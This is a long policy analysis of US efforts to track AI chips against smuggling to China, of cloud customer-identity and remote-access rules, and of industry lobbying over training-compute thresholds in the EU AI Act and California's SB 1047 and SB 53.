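Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that smugglers can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it arrive early. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. The method also relies on the chip's cryptographic key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

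### How much smuggling is there?

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He abandoned that position at the Senate hearing in December 2026, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), but maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

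The evidence against Huang's earlier claim was already substantial. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company typically imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A *Financial Times* investigation found that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. These totals are uncertain because smugglers hide their trade, but both suggest billions of dollars a year.

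In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. The indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, apparently in the same case, gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee voted on it a week later.

FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, also cites the discovery of TSMC-made chips inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. This is a weaker argument for tracking, because the problem seems to have been who ordered the chips from TSMC, which a location check on exported Nvidia processors would not have caught.

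### Backdoors and kill switches

After Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. According to Transformer, Nvidia saw backdoors and tracking as connected issues because talk of either could make foreign customers lose trust in the company.

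The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the fullest security case against the bill. Companies would sell the same chips to American hospitals, power grids and military contractors, so a flaw in the tracking system could reveal where sensitive computers are and might let attackers disable them. The Senate bill also told officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the centre considers a step towards a kill switch.

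The centre compares this with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip let officials read private messages, whereas a location check would not read the data a chip is processing. The check would use identity checks that Nvidia's chips already support. The company doing the checking, not the government, would hold the location data unless it found signs of diversion or tampering. The bill also says that it does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft directed Commerce to ensure that the required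 mechanisms did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities.

The Clipper comparison is therefore weak for simple location checks. It is stronger as a warning about what might come next. The kill-switch exclusion limits what this bill requires, but Congress could go further in a later one, and some supporters want more control over how chips work. The plans Foster described to Reuters (2025) included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect.

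### Cost and the deadline

In July 2025 the SIA, the technology trade association TechNet and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome". They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. Other critics said the 180-day deadline was unrealistic, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

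IAPS researchers put the cost much lower, Transformer reports. They estimated that the necessary firmware update (a change to the software built into the chip) might cost less than $1 million. They also included 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about six cents for every $1,000 of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year.

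These estimates assume that existing chips can do the job without new hardware, and there is some evidence for that. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Transformer's publisher, says that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. Developers have also demonstrated the method on H100s using servers from Google's cloud, which might make some of the new servers unnecessary. But the estimates leave out the cost of paying staff to investigate slow replies and of visiting sites with no outside connection. Those costs would depend heavily on the number of false alarms.

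IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months, which would have left no spare time under a 180-day deadline. The critics' concern about that deadline was reasonable, and the committee's one-year deadline largely addresses it.

The SIA still called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the account from *MIT Technology Review*. It is one sponsor's recollection of technical talks, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. However, CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia describing software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks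 its own AI chips.

### Will foreign buyers go elsewhere?

The industry also worries that customers who don't want an American-mandated tracker in their data centre might buy from Huawei instead, which would weaken the American hold on the market that the bill is supposed to protect. Huawei's chips are worse and in short supply, so this is probably a bigger risk in the long run than in the next year or two.

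Supporters expect tracking to increase sales, because officials who can check where chips are should be more willing to approve exports to risky places. Easier approval would matter in Malaysia and the other countries under the November 2026 licence rule. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained that the new licensing rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

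How far this answers the objection depends on BIS. If it requires tracking but still rejects just as many applications, buyers take on the burden of tracking without a better chance of approval.

### What tracking would miss

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy doubts that tracking would work across a worldwide market. Customers can fake some kinds of location data, and timing a signal rarely gives a precise position. Even a correct position may not show who owns the chip, since a chip in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

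Precision matters less than this suggests, because enforcers mostly need to know which country a chip is in. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that country-level results would let BIS separate chips that were very likely still in place from those worth investigating. He said BIS currently has no idea which chips to look at first.

Shell companies are a more serious problem because a location check cannot show who is renting a chip. A Chinese company could use thousands of processors in Singapore without being detected by the check. The Chip Security Act would need to work alongside the separate rules on remote access and cloud customers' identities.

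Trade associations also object that many secure data centres have no outside connection and so could not answer a ping. The bill's alternatives to pings solve that problem but are easier to cheat. Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler who knew the date could have the right chips there.

### Who would profit from a mandate

In June 2026, a group of companies that track shipments signed a letter supporting the bill. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* makes a similar case. GeoComply and the signatories would have a larger market if the law required tracking, so they fit Yandle's description of bootleggers. Their support is weak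 evidence that the bill is good policy, though their experience is relevant to whether tracking is feasible.

These vendors are much smaller than Nvidia and probably didn't produce a unanimous committee vote by themselves. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 helped more. It recommended exploring location verification, so Republicans could vote for the bill without opposing the president, which they couldn't do with the GAIN AI Act. The industry also says it opposes smuggling, which makes it hard to object to the bill's aim rather than its methods.

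### Why Nvidia built a tracker anyway

Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The free tool helps data-centre operators monitor the condition of their chips and confirm the chips' identity. It also estimates where the chips are from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By late November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large training cluster might contain.

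Nvidia's location-verification tool was optional at first, which limited its value against smuggling because a shell company would not sign up, though an honest one might for the maintenance data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia's new compliance programme will make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, and that the records will feed BIS audits. Voltgrid News (2026) notes in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* that Nvidia gave no start date.

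A company can have sound commercial reasons to offer such a tool while its trade association fights a mandate. It can decide which customers must use the tool, drop the requirement if too many object, and point to the tool as proof that a law is unnecessary. Under a mandate, officials would set the terms, and a failed check would alert Nvidia to a possible diversion it might otherwise not have known about, which would expose it to legal risk.

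David Sacks offered a less flattering explanation, that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Nvidia earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up. But a mandate would also bind AMD, which would help Nvidia because customers who disliked tracking could not avoid it by switching to another American supplier.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. His written testimony praised Fleet Intelligence but did not mention the Chip Security Act.

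## How did industry respond to reporting and customer-identity rules?

Tracking chips does not reveal who is renting them or what those customers are training. The US government has tried to find out by making AI developers report their largest training runs and making cloud companies identify foreign customers. Congress has also considered extending export controls to rented chips. Anthropic and Microsoft proposed similar rules in 2023, while other parts of the industry attacked the government's versions.

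| Measure | What a company would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Report training runs above 10^26 operations, security measures and safety test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | Make such reports every quarter | No known final rule |
| Cloud customer-identity proposal, January 2024 | Verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models | No known final rule |
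| Remote Access Security Act | Get a licence to rent certain chips to certain foreigners, if BIS required one | Passed the House, not the Senate |

### Reporting large training runs

Biden's order covered planned training runs as well as finished models. A developer had to give the Commerce Department its safety test results and report who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

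In September 2024 BIS proposed making this reporting routine. Companies would report each quarter on current work and plans for the next six months, then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

The leading labs had already promised or proposed similar measures. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and share information about risks. Anthropic had gone further a month earlier, suggesting a confidential registry where developers would record large training runs with their national government before starting them. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licensing the most powerful models and requiring advance notice of large training runs. So neither company objected in principle to officials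 knowing about such runs, though they could still dislike the specific questions officials asked.

Confidentiality was an obvious worry, because a six-month forecast of who will train what, and on how large a cluster, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which generally bars officials from publishing confidential business information they collect under it, but doesn't protect that information if someone hacks the government.

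The use of the Defense Production Act also gave opponents their main legal argument. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to secure military production, and critics said that ordinary AI development was not the kind of emergency it was meant for. The Act does let the government demand information from industry, and Commerce had long used it to survey defence suppliers. But a standing quarterly reporting requirement goes further than an occasional survey, so a court might have been less willing to uphold it. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

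NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to the whole order, saying it would keep new competitors out of the market and greatly expand federal power. The complaint about competitors is weak when applied to the reporting threshold. A company renting H100s at $2 an hour and running them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about 70 million chip-hours, costing $140 million, to reach 10^26 operations. Few start-ups could afford that. But the cost falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would eventually have covered smaller companies.

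The change of government ended the reporting duty. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order. BIS published its proposal two months later, so the comments companies sent it that autumn can't have prompted the promise, though earlier lobbying may have helped. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI start-ups, endorsed Trump that July, citing AI policy among their reasons. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which also removed the basis for BIS's proposal. Developers still face compute thresholds under EU and some state laws.

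### Identifying foreign cloud customers

The cloud proposal began under a Republican president. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, because he was concerned about hackers renting American servers to attack American targets. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreigners who train powerful AI models, and in January 2024 Commerce put both duties into one proposed rule.

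A cloud provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out who really owned the customer, and verify all this. It would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers did the same, and certify its programme to Commerce every year. If it learned that a foreign customer was training a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report this. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later.

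When Commerce first asked for views on customer checks in 2021, companies and trade associations raised concerns about cost, privacy and the risk of losing foreign business. Many preferred that providers focus on suspicious behaviour instead of checking every customer's identity. The 2024 proposal partly accommodated this preference by allowing Commerce to exempt providers that ran an approved programme for detecting abuse.

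The strongest objection to the proposal's scope is that it covered very small accounts. A foreign lab training a frontier model spends many millions of dollars, and the provider's sales staff already know it well. But the identity checks would also have applied to a student in Brazil renting a small server for a few dollars a month. Providers would also have had to collect enough information from American customers to confirm that they were American. Exempting small accounts would have removed most of this burden and kept the information about AI, but the rule would then have done little about hackers, who don't need much computing power.

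Microsoft had accepted the general idea of customer-identity rules. Its 2023 paper proposed adapting banks' "know your customer" duties to AI, so that the operators of powerful models, and of the data centres that run them, would know who their users were.

It is harder to say what stopped this proposal. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. The Biden administration also failed to finish the rule in the almost nine months it had left after comments closed in April 2024. Industry resistance may have slowed the rule, and so may BIS's work on the Diffusion Rule during the same months.

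### The comparison with banks

American banks have had to verify new customers' identities for more than two decades, under rules that followed the 2001 Patriot Act. A 2016 Treasury rule also required them to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer, and the cloud proposal used the same threshold. Banks must also report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them if a customer sues over a report.

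Cloud companies may want legal protection for reporting customers without a duty to report them. In June 2026 the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer said the bill would give companies the legal clarity to do so. A voluntary system helps providers that already want to report a customer but does little about those that would rather keep the revenue.

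Banks also face less risk than cloud providers of losing customers to foreign competitors with laxer rules. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Cloud computing has no equivalent. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers and their resellers, but not OVHcloud in France or Alibaba in China, so foreign customers who didn't want to identify themselves could have used those companies instead.

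Checks on AI training might do better than bank checks, which critics can fault for catching very little. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. A launderer can split a large sum into many small deposits and lose almost nothing, but splitting a training run among several cloud providers slows it down because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Better methods of training across distant data centres would weaken this advantage over bank checks.

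### Which competitors a rule reaches

A large cloud company has some reason to accept customer checks if its competitors must make them too. If a compliance department costs $5 million a year, a provider with $100 billion in revenue would spend five cents per $1,000 of revenue on it, and a provider with $50 million would spend $100 per $1,000. The smaller provider would have to raise its prices or accept much lower profits.

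The 2024 proposal offered Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over small American providers, but also put them at risk of losing business abroad. The advantage would disappear if customers could move to a foreign company that doesn't check their identities.

A rule attached to the chip avoids much of this problem, since cloud companies outside China mostly use American chips too. The November 2026 rule works this way. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies will have to identify their end users. A Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by leaving Microsoft for a Malaysian provider that uses Nvidia chips, though it could still switch to one that uses Huawei's.

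Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers chips whose use changes after export. An operator that bought chips for local hospitals would need to check again before renting them to a Chinese lab. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest, because BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres.

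Chinese companies responded before the rule came out. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) relays a Reuters report, citing three unnamed people, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing computing capacity abroad and that other companies had approached data-centre operators. Early contracts may not help them much, because existing data centres above the rule's computing-power threshold must also get a licence or risk restrictions on future chip deliveries.

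### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls the delivery of chips because BIS has long said that it does not control their rental. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) warns of exceptions, since giving someone remote access to controlled technology could count as an export, and Americans might need a licence to support certain activities. But a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

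The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct power over such rentals. Michael Lawler, a Republican, sponsored it in the House, and his Republican colleague Bill Huizenga argued in the floor debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

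The bill's broad wording probably helped it win so many votes. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as use of a controlled item by any "foreign person" over a network, if the commerce secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. One cosponsor told the House that this meant people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition names no countries, and the bill doesn't list any chips. Cloud companies would have little to comply with until BIS filled in those details.

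Cloud companies therefore have more reason to lobby BIS over the eventual rules than to fight the bill. They also have reason to worry that the bill's definition includes access on a "negligent" basis. The bill preserves the existing standard of intent for criminal cases, but a provider that failed to notice a customer's Chinese parent company might still face a civil penalty. That risk would push providers towards customer checks like those in the 2024 proposal, even if BIS never wrote a separate rule requiring them.

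Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill's aim but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A narrow definition gives providers more certainty but also a reason to design services that fall just outside it, much as Nvidia designed chips just below the export limits.

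In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged Senate leaders to prioritise the bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and this one went to the Banking Committee. In July, Freshfields still gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the defence bill. But that month Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three chip bills as likely additions to the defence bill, and this bill was not among them.

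The December version of the AI OVERWATCH Act includes remote-access language, so part of the idea may pass anyway. Faisal describes that language as aimed at overseas data centres, so it may be narrower than McCormick's bill. If the Senate doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

The November rule makes the bill less urgent but doesn't replace it. An export rule does not appear to apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The bill would cover that rental, so it would affect the American data centres where the largest cloud companies keep much of their computing power.

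The bill would also strengthen BIS's legal position. Morrison Foerster says some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies are contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest those statements in their comments to BIS.

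## How did lobbying shape training-compute thresholds in Europe and the US states?

Biden's requirement that developers report training runs above 10^26 operations lasted less than 15 months, but European and state lawmakers have put similar thresholds into laws that are harder to revoke. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. California and New York use 10^26 and add a test of the developer's revenue. Companies rarely changed these thresholds but were much more successful at weakening the duties attached to them.

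### Counting the operations

A simple approximation shows which models cross a threshold:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model processes, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

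Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported. The estimate is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with the same model.

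Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. V3 was still one of the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024.

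The approximation also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The EU and California both count computing power from more than the first round of training, but lawyers can still argue about what belongs in the total.

### Regulating uses or models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. Software for sorting job applications would count as "high-risk" and face strict duties, but the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models that could do this task among many others. France, which chaired the negotiations among EU governments in early 2022, proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, and the governments adopted a version of this in December 2022. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Its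 version would have made developers of all "foundation models" assess risks, test their models and register them.

American companies, including Microsoft and Google, wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a risky task, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), a summary of a *TIME* investigation. OpenAI made a similar argument in a seven-page paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." The original investigation, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), contrasted the company's private requests with its public calls for stronger guardrails.

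One reasonable argument for regulating how AI models are used is that the same model can write poems or reject loan applicants, and a bank knows when it is using one to assess loans. But the bank can't inspect how OpenAI trained the model, and no customer can fix a model that helps people build weapons. Regulating uses would also move most of the cost from a few large developers to their many customers.

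Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, obtained documents about the earlier drafts. Its *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of direct pressure from American technology companies and a late intervention by the US government. OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. The Parliament's version did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself, but it did add new duties for foundation models.

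### The revolt of November 2023

By autumn 2023, negotiators were moving towards a tiered system with heavier duties for the most capable models. On 9 November, at a technical meeting of EU governments, representatives of several countries rejected any rules for foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. *AI Act at risk* attributes the reversal by France, Germany and Italy to pressure from national AI companies.

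Those companies were mainly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had opened a lobbying office that summer. Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, ran its lobbying. Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies (Fortune, 2023). In Fortune's view, the two governments cared more about these companies than about helping American ones.

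France, Germany and Italy then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation". Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that under the proposal developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Critics writing for Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, objected that no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law.

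American companies were lobbying hard too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) found that 86 per cent of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. That figure shows who had access to the Commission, but it was the French, German and Italian governments, not the Commission, that changed position, and EU transparency rules reveal much less about who lobbied them.

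### The compromise at 10^25

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after some 36 hours of talks. It divided general-purpose models into two tiers. Every developer has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, although open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, attack them to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*).

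Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model whose training computation exceeds the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the upper of the two tiers. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, using criteria such as its number of users.

The threshold suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, would have needed some 240 trillion training tokens to reach it, many times more than anyone used. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that the two start-ups, together with Big Tech, had "successfully captured" the process.

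The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the revolt helped to confine the expensive duties to models that no European company had yet built. France, Germany and Italy had asked for codes without penalties, but the final law has binding duties and fines. The law's compute threshold is also hard to explain as a favor to the largest companies, because copying the 10^26 reporting threshold that Biden's order had set less than six weeks earlier would probably have exempted GPT-4.

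In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had posed as Europe's alternative to Big Tech while negotiating with Microsoft. Regardless of the partnership, both companies had wanted lighter rules for models.

### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

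The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Drafting the code gave companies a second chance to influence the rules. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it with about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that the Act's vague concept of systemic risk leaves private actors to decide much of what the term means.

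Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported in April 2025 that, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the code and had "enjoyed structural advantages" from early on. For example, model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Some special access is hard to avoid when only a few companies have trained such models, but it also let them tell the drafters, with fewer critics present, which duties were "impractical".

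The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Signatories have to assess four risks in every systemic-risk model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier draft also required them to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, which the final code lists only as a risk to consider.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. A week earlier, Mistral had joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

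Meta had particular reasons to object. It let people download Llama 3.1's weights, so it could not monitor what they did with the model or take it back after an incident. The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and the 405-billion-parameter version is well over the training-compute threshold.

Although Meta refused to sign, it must still show by other means that it meets the same duties. Its competitors did not gain complete legal protection by signing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

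The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $164.5 billion in 2024, the maximum fine would be roughly $4.9 billion.

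Enforcement still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter from safety groups and researchers, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute. A developer just above the threshold of 10^25 operations has a reason to undercount, and officials can't easily check the figure.

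### Pressure to raise the European threshold

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from a range of developers. European companies were approaching the threshold or had already crossed it. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have passed it if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published how many it used, but Meta was already using more.

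France and Germany then asked the EU to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who worries about catastrophic risks and had helped lead the drafting of the code, was an unlikely ally. He and other experts also wanted a better way for developers to rebut the presumption. The proposal therefore had both moral and commercial supporters, something like the combination Yandle described.

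Lobbying to change the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act has still not succeeded. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the threshold. Its official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, amends Articles 50 and 56 but nothing between them, and the threshold is in Article 51. No later act is known to have changed it.

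One change in the Omnibus does suit companies that have not signed the code. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new version no longer includes this power, so it would be harder for the Commission to extend the code to a company like Meta.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove a model like Llama 3.1 405B from the upper tier unless the Commission put it back individually. But if the threshold stays where it is, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has to supervise a growing list of models that are no longer near the frontier.

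### SB 1047 in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and others that performed about as well. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training it. A new state agency would have overseen compliance, and developers who lied about their models' safety could have faced prosecution for perjury.

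Start-ups and their investors said the bill would frighten people away from building AI. In June Wiener limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and dropped the test of similar performance. Open-source developers worried about being held responsible for versions that other people modified. A later amendment shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

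Anthropic got the most visible changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the new agency and stopped the state from punishing developers for poor safety plans before any harm occurred. In August Wiener dropped the agency and sharply limited lawsuits filed before any harm. He also removed the perjury provision and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". He credited Anthropic with several of the amendments. The company then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it.

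Other companies remained opposed. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. Meta said the bill would discourage open-source releases, and Google also opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran one of the loudest campaigns against it, on behalf of what it calls "little tech". Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill but called the decision tough.

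The legislature passed SB 1047 easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The bill's opponents, by contrast, had mostly complained that it covered too much. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, which suggests that the metric was not his main objection to SB 1047.

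### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. One of the group's leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and incident reporting. It described training compute as a useful threshold, but one best combined with other measures.

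Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish basic safety information when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The law does not specify when a model is too dangerous to release.

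| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general ban | No general ban |
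| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours |
| Cloud providers | Had to identify customers renting enough compute to train a covered model | No such duty | No such duty |
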